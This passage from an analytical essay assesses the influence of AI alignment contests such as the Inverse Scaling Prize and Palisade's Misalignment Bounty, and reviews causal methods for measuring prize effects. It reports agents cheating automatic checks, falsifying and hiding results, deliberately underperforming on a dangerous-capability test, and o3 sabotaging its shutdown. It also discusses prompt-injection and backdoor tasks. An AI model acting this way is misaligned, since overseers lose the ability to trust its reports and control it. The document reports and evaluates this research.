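The organizers' analysis, by McKenzie and colleagues, lists the winners as co-authors, so it counts as self-uptake. The team ran the tasks on ten model families besides GPT-4 and sorted the tasks by likely cause of failure, such as memorized text that overrides an instruction.

Because of the same author list, later work by any organizer counts as self-uptake for all eleven winning tasks under the co-authorship rule, even if the organizer and the winner barely know each other. Najoung Kim, who shares first authorship of the PaLM study, is also an author of the organizers' paper. The PaLM study came out before that paper, so it still counts as independent unless its authors had already written with a winner. Nobody can complete that check for Hindsight Neglect, because the winner is anonymous.

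*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) has no such connection to the organizers' paper. It tested whether a model can get worse at a task during training, using Pythia, a family of openly available models. The largest Pythia model got worse at eight tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression from the contest. This extends the winning answers from model size to length of training.

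Some tests were much smaller. Under the second-round announcement, a commenter reported trying a variation on Prompt Injection, which requires a model to copy out a command without obeying it. When the commenter made the first letter of the command lower case, like the other sentences in the prompt, one of OpenAI's models gave the right first word with more than 99% probability. Another commenter noticed that the correct answer to every question in Modus Tollens is "yes", so a model that always answers yes would get full marks without using any logic. A citation count could easily miss comments like these, but the first did test a winning answer.

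People also reuse tests by copying code. *Results from the language model hackathon* reports that a four-person team took up Hindsight Neglect after the first round. Several winning tasks are included in a copy of lm-evaluation-harness, a toolkit for testing language models, which someone uploaded to Hugging Face under the title *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*. A search for the winners' names would probably miss it. This packaging makes the tasks very easy to run, but it isn't evidence that anybody ran them.

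### Memo Trap's second career

Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu won a second-round prize for Memo Trap. In one question, the model has to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". A model that recites the proverb writes "fonder" and fails.

By 2025, researchers were using Memo Trap to study other problems. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare ways of correcting six models when they rely on what they memorized instead of the prompt. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) uses four of the dataset's subtasks to study hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Both papers count as grade 3 because they ran the winning task.

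Neither use depends on inverse scaling. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* aimed to improve six fairly small models, of up to 8 billion parameters each. The winners' questions have therefore remained useful even without the claim that won the prize. The judges would have had difficulty foreseeing this, because they scored entries on how clearly larger models did worse.

Both papers credit a 2023 release by Liu and Liu, so someone who followed only citations of the organizers' paper could miss them. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* says it took its choice of tests from an earlier influential paper, which had paired Memo Trap with NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered source texts. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* uses the same pair. Once a test is part of a standard set, later researchers may adopt it simply to make their scores comparable. That still counts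 as use, but each new paper is weaker evidence of the test's merits than the first.

### Longer reasoning, and a phrase without the tasks

Newer models can spend more computation on a question by writing out more reasoning before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where this makes answers worse. They ran nine of the eleven winning tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The table compares the results with PaLM's.

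| Winning task | What the model has to do | Larger PaLM models, 2022 | Longer reasoning, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | U-shaped | Better |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | U-shaped | Better for o3 and o4-mini, worse for Claude |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Worse | Better for Claude, fairly stable for the others |
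| Prompt Injection | Copy a command without obeying it | Worse | Not run |
| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid argument | U-shaped | Above 98% throughout |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Worse | Better for Claude |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | U-shaped | Flat |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shaped | Not run |
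| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Worse | Flat |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | U-shaped | Little change |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Better | Little change |

Because the old tasks showed so little inverse scaling, Gema and colleagues wrote new ones. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant mathematics, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90% when it reasoned at length. Gema and colleagues also reran tests by Perez and colleagues, who had also reported inverse scaling.

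The paper therefore includes results on the winning tasks, but its headline results come from new material. Without those tasks, it would lose an appendix and its evidence that longer reasoning and larger model size cause different failures, so it counts as an extension. However, it is self-uptake under the co-authorship rule because its last author, Ethan Perez, helped organize the contest.

One of the two tasks it left out was Prompt Injection. This is unfortunate because the organizers wrote in 2023 that models seemed likely to keep showing inverse scaling on this kind of attack.

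High scores on the other tasks also warrant some caution, because the questions have been public for years and recent models may have seen them in training. OpenAI left out GPT-4's results on BIG-bench, another public collection of tests, after finding that parts of it had accidentally ended up in the training data. There is no evidence that this happened with the contest's tasks, but the risk grows as a public test gets older.

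Other recent papers use the term "inverse scaling" but not the contest's test cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites the contest but looks for inverse scaling in standard benchmarks, and finds 115 problems on which larger models do worse. It reports a very large effect on those problems, which is partly to be expected because they were selected for showing the effect. The contest's private models were a safeguard against this kind of selection. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) also relies on existing benchmarks, but looks for the effect in models that process images. It finds 13 kinds of question, including jigsaw puzzles, on which larger models do worse in at least three of four model families.

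Using the phrase "inverse scaling" is poor evidence that a later paper built on the contest, because the contest didn't invent it. The organizers cite a 2022 paper on truthfulness by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans for the concept.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) falls in between and gets a 2, because it explains Hindsight Neglect at some length and reprints the organizers' 2023 graph but runs no experiments. The task is still useful as a teaching example more than three years after GPT-4 answered every question correctly. A longer search might well find 2026 papers that reran the winning tasks.

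### Palisade's bounty for misbehaving agents

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, offered a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing goals that people hadn't intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 295 submissions arrived between 5 August and 9 September. Palisade paid for nine, with one award of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The awards totalled $3,750, less than a single third prize in the Inverse Scaling Prize.

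Each entry contained a description, instructions for an agent and a sealed-off computing environment for the agent to work in. Palisade ran the entries with an agent based on OpenAI's o3. A language model searched the records for misbehaviour, and people then reviewed all the examples.

Three of the eight judging criteria were about the audience. A scenario had to be interesting enough to spread widely, present a threat that non-experts would understand, and be explainable in two or three sentences. It also had to be new, be plausible, be within the abilities of current or near-future AI, and have a harmful or unethical outcome. The misbehaviour had to arise without contrived instructions.

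In several of the winning scenarios, the agent cheated to pass an automatic check, for instance by breaking the rules of a game or falsifying a result, and sometimes hid what it had done. In another, it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

The last criterion conflicts with the format because entrants could keep adjusting a scenario until an agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour. They mark suggestive phrases in the winning instructions but didn't test whether the agents would behave better without those phrases. A single example also can't show how often something happens. For comparison, Turtayev and colleagues cite an experiment in which o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

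The obvious next step is to remove the suggestive phrases, run each scenario a hundred times on several models and report the rates. Palisade has put the submissions online and invited others to try variations. Anyone who does will probably name the dataset, so follow-up work should be easy to trace.

A quick web search finds no such reuse by others, but a proper search would also need to cover papers that cite the bounty and code that loads the dataset, so the right label for now is "not traced". The uptake scale may also understate the bounty's value, because the bounty aimed partly to raise public awareness of AI risks, and a newspaper story that reached millions of people would rank only as a mention.

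### How long to wait

Turtayev and colleagues published their paper on 3 November 2025, so other researchers have had about 13 months to use the scenarios. To publish a study using them in that time, someone would have had to notice the dataset, plan and run the study, and write it up.

How much 13 months of silence reveals depends on how quickly people usually take up such material. Suppose that researchers eventually use half of all datasets like this one, and that the median delay before they do is $m$ months. If uptake arrives at a steady rate, the share of it that has appeared after $t$ months is

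$$1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

With a median delay of three years, only 22% would have appeared after 13 months. If a thorough search detects 60% of what has appeared, finding nothing lowers the chance of eventual use from 50% to about 46%. With a median delay of six months, 78% would have appeared, and the same failed search would lower the chance to about 35%. (All the rates are invented.)

The other contests suggest that both delays are realistic. A search thirteen months after the Inverse Scaling Prize closed would have found the PaLM study, the GPT-4 graph and the organizers' paper, but none of the work from 2025. Arguments can take much longer to draw follow-up work. Infra-Bayesianism came two years after Kosoy's prize-winning essay, and the first working agent based on it came eight years after the essay. Thorstad's critique of Thornley appeared about three years after the award.

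The Inverse Scaling Prize probably had a faster start than most contests. Anthropic and DeepMind ran its tasks during the judging, and OpenAI gave entrants free credits, so all three companies knew about it before it ended. Palisade's scenarios also take more work to run than a list of multiple-choice questions.

Test material becomes less useful as it ages. Palisade judged its scenarios with o3, and newer agents may behave differently or recognize a published scenario as a test. By the time enough years have passed to judge whether people used the dataset, it may be most useful as a record of how agents behaved in 2025.

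## Separating the effect of a prize from the effect of its winners

People who win alignment contests tend to be good at alignment research, and many of them would have influenced the field without winning. Comparing winners with everyone else therefore attributes to the prize some influence that came from ability the winners already had. Statisticians divide the difference in influence between the two groups into a treatment effect, which winning caused, and a selection effect, which would have existed anyway.

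Write $Y_1$ for a person's later success if they win and $Y_0$ for their success if they don't. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid \text{won}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \text{lost}]}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{won}]}_{\text{treatment}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \text{won}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \text{lost}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

Suppose that five years after a contest, 60% of the winners and 20% of the other entrants work on alignment, and that 50% of the winners would have done so without winning. The gap between the groups is 40 percentage points, but the prize accounts for only 10 of them. Nobody can observe the 50%, because it describes what the winners would have done if they had lost. Researchers who study science have several ways to estimate it from people or papers that closely resemble the winners.

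### Citations to work that already existed

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, appoints mid-career scientists as investigators. The appointment is a major honour, but it also brings a large research budget, so an investigator's later papers may be better because the lab has more money. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, avoided this problem by looking only at papers the investigators published before their appointment. An award can't improve a paper that already exists, so any jump in its citations must come from a change in how other people see it.

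They started with 424 investigators and 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. For each of the investigators' earlier papers, they looked for a twin by one of the other scientists. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, have about the same number of authors, and have an almost identical citation record up to the appointment. They found twins for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

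The appointment made little difference to most of these papers. For those published two or more years beforehand, the graphs show no clear boost. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, when the average twin had 68. The boost was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and also larger for papers on newer subjects and for less eminent investigators. This makes sense if readers use an award as a clue when they can't easily judge the work.

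Azoulay and colleagues also tried a looser comparison of papers published after the appointment, matching the scientists' records but not the quality of individual papers. The investigators' papers seemed to gain about 12% in citations. When the researchers also required paired papers to come from the same journal, more than a third of that advantage disappeared.

Even the strict comparison is weak for recent papers. A paper a few months old has hardly any citation record to match, and the panel may have chosen an investigator because it recognized that a recent paper was unusually good. The researchers did check whether the extra citations came mainly from the scientific elite that supplies the panel's members, and found that they did not.

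In some ways alignment contests are a promising place to look for this kind of boost, because many winners were little known, their ideas were new, and the quality of an alignment proposal is hard to judge. But most winning entries have no citation record from before the award, since their authors wrote them for the contest and often published them only afterward, if at all.

The AI Alignment Prize is an exception, since it paid for work that was already public. Someone could pair each winning post with another LessWrong post from the same month that had similar karma before the results were announced, then count the later pingbacks to both, excluding the link every winner automatically gets from the prize announcement. This would be worth an afternoon's work, but with 17 awards, one very popular post could decide the result.

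### Applicants who only just missed

A near-miss comparison sets the weakest winners against the strongest losers. The Dutch research council ranks recent PhDs who apply for an early-career grant and funds everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line have nearly identical scores, so which of them get funded is close to random. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared these two groups to test the "Matthew effect", the tendency of success to bring more success.

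| Later outcome | Two places below the line | Two places above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Had become a full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

(Each column covers the two ranks nearest the line.) Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the first grant. The grant changed people's careers, but Bol and colleagues found no jump at the line in publications or citations.

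Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. From the percentages above, about 44% of the narrow winners who applied got one, against 25% of the narrow losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap.

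A much larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. It covered more than 100,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. So selection accounted for most of the original 11-point gap. However, the funders mostly had no strict cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate where it was. Reviewers may also have had reasons for their borderline decisions that predict later success.

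Traag and colleagues also re-examined a finding that early failure makes researchers stronger. Rejected applicants who came back a few years later had more highly cited work than applicants who had won the first time. But rejected people are probably more likely to come back if their research is going well, so this comparison leaves out those who did badly and gave up. It would be easy to make the same mistake with alignment contests by comparing winners only with the most determined losing entrants, those who still post on the Alignment Forum.

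When there is no cutoff line, researchers can reweight the losers so that on average they resemble the winners. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, did this for 814 finalists in a British medical funding competition, 408 of whom won. They balanced the groups on age, previous grants, publications and other recorded characteristics. Winning increased later research income but had no significant overall effect on publications or citations. Women who won did receive more citations than women who lost. In interviews, women stressed the protected research time and also mentioned mentoring and the maternity policies. A cash prize provides none of these, so a contest may not have the same benefit. The method also can't adjust for anything the panel noticed that wasn't recorded.

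### Thirty-two winners and 24 honorable mentions

The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge looks like the best candidate for comparing winners with near misses, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave 24 honorable mentions as well as 32 prizes. Someone could check how many people in each group were working on alignment in 2026, but the groups are so small that only a very large effect would be detectable.

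If about half of the people in both groups are in the field, the smallest difference that a standard test would probably detect is

$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate of 50%, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The square root comes to 0.135, so

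$$d \approx 2.8 \times 0.135 \approx 0.38$$

The share of winners in the field would therefore have to be about 38 percentage points higher than the share of people with honorable mentions. For example, if 12 of the 24 people with honorable mentions were in the field, about 28 of the 32 winners would have to be.

A realistic effect is probably much smaller than that. The table applies the same formula, with the same base rate, to other comparisons.

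| Comparison | People in each group | Difference it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's winners and honorable mentions | 32 and 24 | 38 points |
| All 76 awards in the five contests, and as many near misses | 76 and 76 | 23 points |
| Enough people to detect the Dutch effect on winning a later grant | About 150 and 150 | 16 points |
| Enough people to detect a much smaller effect | About 4,400 and 4,400 | 3 points |

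The second row is generous, because it treats every award as if it went to a different person. Vanessa Kosoy alone won three.

If winning ARC's prize raised someone's chance of an alignment career by 16 percentage points, the comparison would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the effect. Any significant result would also overstate the effect by more than half, because an observed difference has to reach about 26 points to be significant in this test.

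The numbers are even less helpful for measuring uptake of the proposals themselves. Hardly any later work has a demonstrable link to a winning proposal, so the winners can't be 38 points ahead on that measure, even if no later work can be linked to an honorable mention.

A more basic obstacle is that the runners-up also seem to be anonymous. In its final results, ARC credits people by name for the prize-winning approaches, but apparently not for the honorable mentions. The first-round announcement doesn't name anyone who fell short either. ARC presumably still knows whom it paid $1,000, so it could run the comparison itself or ask those people to take part.

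The honorable mentions might not be true near misses, however. ARC published no scores, and an entry rejected because of a known counterexample could have been much worse than the weakest winner or only one idea short of winning. ARC's standards also shifted during the contest, which would help the comparison if it made some decisions arbitrary, but nobody outside ARC can tell which ones. And an honorable mention from a respected group is itself a small award, so the comparison would measure only what a full prize adds.

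Even a perfect comparison of winners with near-misses would leave out the contest's effect on entrants whether or not they win, which is a large part of what contests are for. If ARC's contest led both a winner and a runner-up to take up alignment, their careers would look alike, and the estimated effect of winning would be zero. Kosoy credited the AI Alignment Prize with getting her essay written, an effect that came before the judges had read it.

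Future contests could make the comparison easier by choosing among borderline entries at random. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary of the study by Traag and colleagues from the Research on Research Institute, mentions funders that do this with grant applications. A random draw would remove the selection problem among those entries, although organizers would have to combine many contests to get enough of them. Traag also suggests telling people how close they came and encouraging them to try again. That would cost a contest almost nothing, and the Dutch results suggest that discouragement does real harm.

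### Growth of a whole topic

A prize could also help a field by drawing attention to a question, even if nobody uses the winning answer. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, looked for this effect in 405 scientific prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which its winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics. They compared each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown similarly on six measures over the ten years before the prize.

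Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics had about 40% more papers a year than matched topics. They also attracted 37% more new researchers and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. Growth was greater when the prize rewarded recent work, was specific to one discipline or came with money. In a subset of 2,853 topics, funding from the US National Institutes of Health didn't explain the difference.

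This seems encouraging for alignment contests, which pay money for recent work in one field, though Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as statistical and not causal. Experts on a prize committee may recognize that a topic is about to grow quickly before the number of papers rises, and two topics with the same past can have very different prospects.

This problem is probably worse for contests that pose a question, because the organizers choose topics they already intend to promote. If interest in latent knowledge grew after ARC's contest, ARC's report and job openings might explain the growth without the prizes.

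There are also too few topics to learn much from. The contests since 2022 have covered about five: latent knowledge, shutdown, goal misgeneralization, inverse scaling and misbehaving agents. If prizes made no difference, each topic would have an even chance of outgrowing its matches, and all five would do so about 3% of the time. Seeing all five do so would therefore be fairly strong evidence of an effect. But in the large study, only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches. At that rate, all five would do so about 8% of the time, so we would usually miss an effect as large as the one in ordinary science.

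### Medallists and contenders

Winning a prize can also reduce the winner's output. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, is partly meant to encourage its winners to achieve more. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders. They chose the contenders from mathematicians who had won at least one of six other major prizes but not the medal, keeping those whose early work was cited most.

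The two groups published at similar rates until the medal. Afterwards, the medallists published 0.9 to 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, a fall of roughly 20%. They also took on slightly fewer students. About half of the fall in papers came from a greater willingness to try unfamiliar subjects, which take time to learn. So some of the medallists were using their new freedom to explore, and a count of papers may undervalue that work.

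This comparison works because chance plays a large part in who gets the medal. The International Mathematical Union's congress awards it only every four years, to at most four people, all under about 40. According to Oded Schramm's obituary in *The New York Times*, he would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

The choice of contenders may still bias the comparison. Two of the six other prizes, the Abel and the Wolf, tend to go to older mathematicians, so a contender who qualified through one of them may have done so partly by staying productive. That would make the medallists look worse. Borjas and Doran got similar results when they left out everyone who had won either prize, so this probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But if the medal committee can tell who is about to do great work, the medallists should have done better than the contenders,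 and the true decline is larger than the estimate.

Suitable contenders would be hard to find in alignment because the field is small and some people win repeatedly. Thane Ruthenis, for example, won money in both 2022 and 2023. Comparing Sam Marks with the other fellows in his 2022 cohort at MATS, the mentoring programme, would have the same flaw as using a comparison group that depends on the Abel Prize. MATS chose the fellows after the contest, and winning may have helped Marks get in.

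The Fields Medal pays about $15,000, less than Marks or Elliott Thornley received, so its effects must come mostly from prestige and the opportunities it brings. Observers of the AI Alignment Prize thought it lacked prestige, so its winners may have missed both the benefits and the distractions. Alexander Turner moved on from studying side effects to other subjects, but he gave intellectual reasons for his doubts, and $10,000 in total would hardly have freed him to work on whatever he liked.

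Matching people on their past records can also miss differences that existed before the prize. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) matched 7,353 winners of 2,460 prizes with scientists who had the same record of papers and citations. About four or five years before the prize, the winners' papers began to be more innovative than those of their matches, by measures such as how unusually they combined earlier work. The gap was widest in the prize year and lasted for the rest of their careers. Anyone who compared the two groups only after the prize would have mistaken this earlier difference for an effect of the prize.

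Contest judges can likewise see things in an entry that don't appear in the author's record. Two students with no publications look identical in a database, even if one has written a brilliant proposal and the other a confused one. To correct for this, new readers would have to score winning and losing entries without knowing the results, but few losing entries are public.

### Dividing the credit

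These designs estimate averages over many people. For a single piece of work, the only evidence may be a guess about what would have happened otherwise. One prizewinner relied on such a guess to calculate a Shapley value, offered Scott Viteri a quarter of the money on that basis, and believed that ARC then paid Viteri that share.

The same sum can divide credit between a prize and an author. Let $a$ be the chance that the author would have produced the work without the prize. As in Viteri's case, there are two possible orders to average. A prize that comes first adds nothing, because a prize without an author produces no work. A prize that comes second raises the chance from $a$ to 1. The shares are therefore

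$$\text{prize} = \frac{0 + (1-a)}{2} = \frac{1-a}{2}, \qquad \text{author} = \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

Viteri's quarter corresponds to the 50% row below.

| Chance of the work without the prize | What the prize changed | Prize's Shapley share | Author's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 95% |

A prize can never get more than half the credit under this rule, even if the work would have been impossible without it. That seems fair for dividing praise or money, since the work would also have been impossible without the author.

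But a funder deciding whether to offer a prize should use the counterfactual effect, shown in the second column. Suppose an essay is worth $40,000 to the funder, the prize costs $7,500, and the author has an 80% chance of writing the essay without the prize. The prize adds a 20% chance of getting the essay, which is worth $8,000, so it is just worth offering. The prize's Shapley share is only 10%, or $4,000, so a funder who used that figure would wrongly decide not to offer it.

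The counterfactual effect can also miss a cause's contribution when another cause would have been enough on its own. Suppose, as a simplification, that either ARC's contest or MATS would have brought Marks into alignment research, but that he would have stayed in mathematics without either. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so each seems to have had no effect. The Shapley value gives each of them one sixth of the credit and Marks two thirds. The contest gets one sixth because it makes the difference in only one of the six orders in which the three can be added, with Marks first, the contest second and MATS third.

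Each calculation is only as good as the guess that goes into it. If the chance of having the idea without Viteri's comment was actually 80%, his share should have been 10%. People also find it hard to imagine what they would have thought of without something they have read. The guess is still useful because it is explicit, so a colleague who remembers the events differently can dispute it.

### Estimating the value of a contest

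Some organizations estimate a contest's effect before there is evidence of it. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) includes an estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at a machine-learning conference. (Trojans, also called backdoors, are hidden triggers.) The contest's budget was $65,000, including $50,000 for prizes.

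The unit of benefit is a "quality-adjusted research year". It stands for a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on defending AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. Work on a more relevant subject counts for more. To get the benefit per person, the model multiplies the factors together and adds them up over a 60-year career:

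$$\text{research years} = s \times b \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, d(t)\, q(t)\, dt$$

$s$ is the value of the person's role compared with a research scientist's, and $b$ is their ability. The other factors, which can change over time, are hours of research $h$, relevance of the subject $r$, productivity $p$, a discount $d$ for later work, and the chance $q$ that the person is still in AI. The benefit of the contest is the total with it minus the total without it.

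Almost everything therefore depends on how much the contest changes what people work on. The Center for AI Safety counts work on trojans as 10 times as valuable as the standard subject, and assumes that contenders who aren't engineers already have an even chance of working on it. Otherwise they work on something worth a tenth of the standard. Their average relevance is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5.05$$

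The model then assumes that 2% of their later research shifts to trojans because of the contest:

$$0.98 \times 5.05 + 0.02 \times 10 \approx 5.15$$

This small increase lasts for years, and it applies to many people because the contest costs only about $300 per contender. Together with the work people do for the contest itself, it adds up to 26 research years, or about 390 research years per million dollars.

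| Programme | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student to work on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Hypothetical prize on a more relevant subject | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |

With a 2% shift, the contest looks more than twice as cost-effective as paying a scientist. If the benefit is proportional to the shift, that advantage disappears at about 0.9%. The estimate for the hypothetical prize in the last row uses the same 2% shift, but towards a subject that the Center for AI Safety considers ten times as relevant as trojans. Most of that prize's lead comes from this judgement.

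A shift of 2% is also far too small to detect in one contest's records. Because half of the research that shifts was already about trojans, the share of work on trojans rises only from 50% to 51%. With a simple yes-or-no measure of what people work on, a test with 80% power would need about 39,000 people in each group, but the contest's cost per head implies roughly 220 contenders. Comparing each person's papers before and after the contest would reduce the number needed, but probably not to a few hundred.

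The Center for AI Safety calls the assumptions in its model "first-pass guesses". Its staff asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. A reader on LessWrong couldn't see where those people's numbers came from or why they believed them. The reader accepted that the model could help its builders turn intuitions into decisions, but thought outsiders learned little from it except what the intuitions were.

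One reply was that the ranking of the programmes didn't depend heavily on these numbers. The reader objected that this was true only if the numbers were wrong by the same factor for every programme. If one programme changed 100 times as many people's research as another, the ranking would change. This objection seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a comparison with paying a scientist, where the funder knows fairly well what work the money will buy.

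The Center for AI Safety would prefer to measure the shift. In a footnote to the model, it recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. For a contest, the natural control group is the entrants who lost, but before announcing the results, the organizers would have to ask all entrants what they were working on, and then keep the losers' answers.
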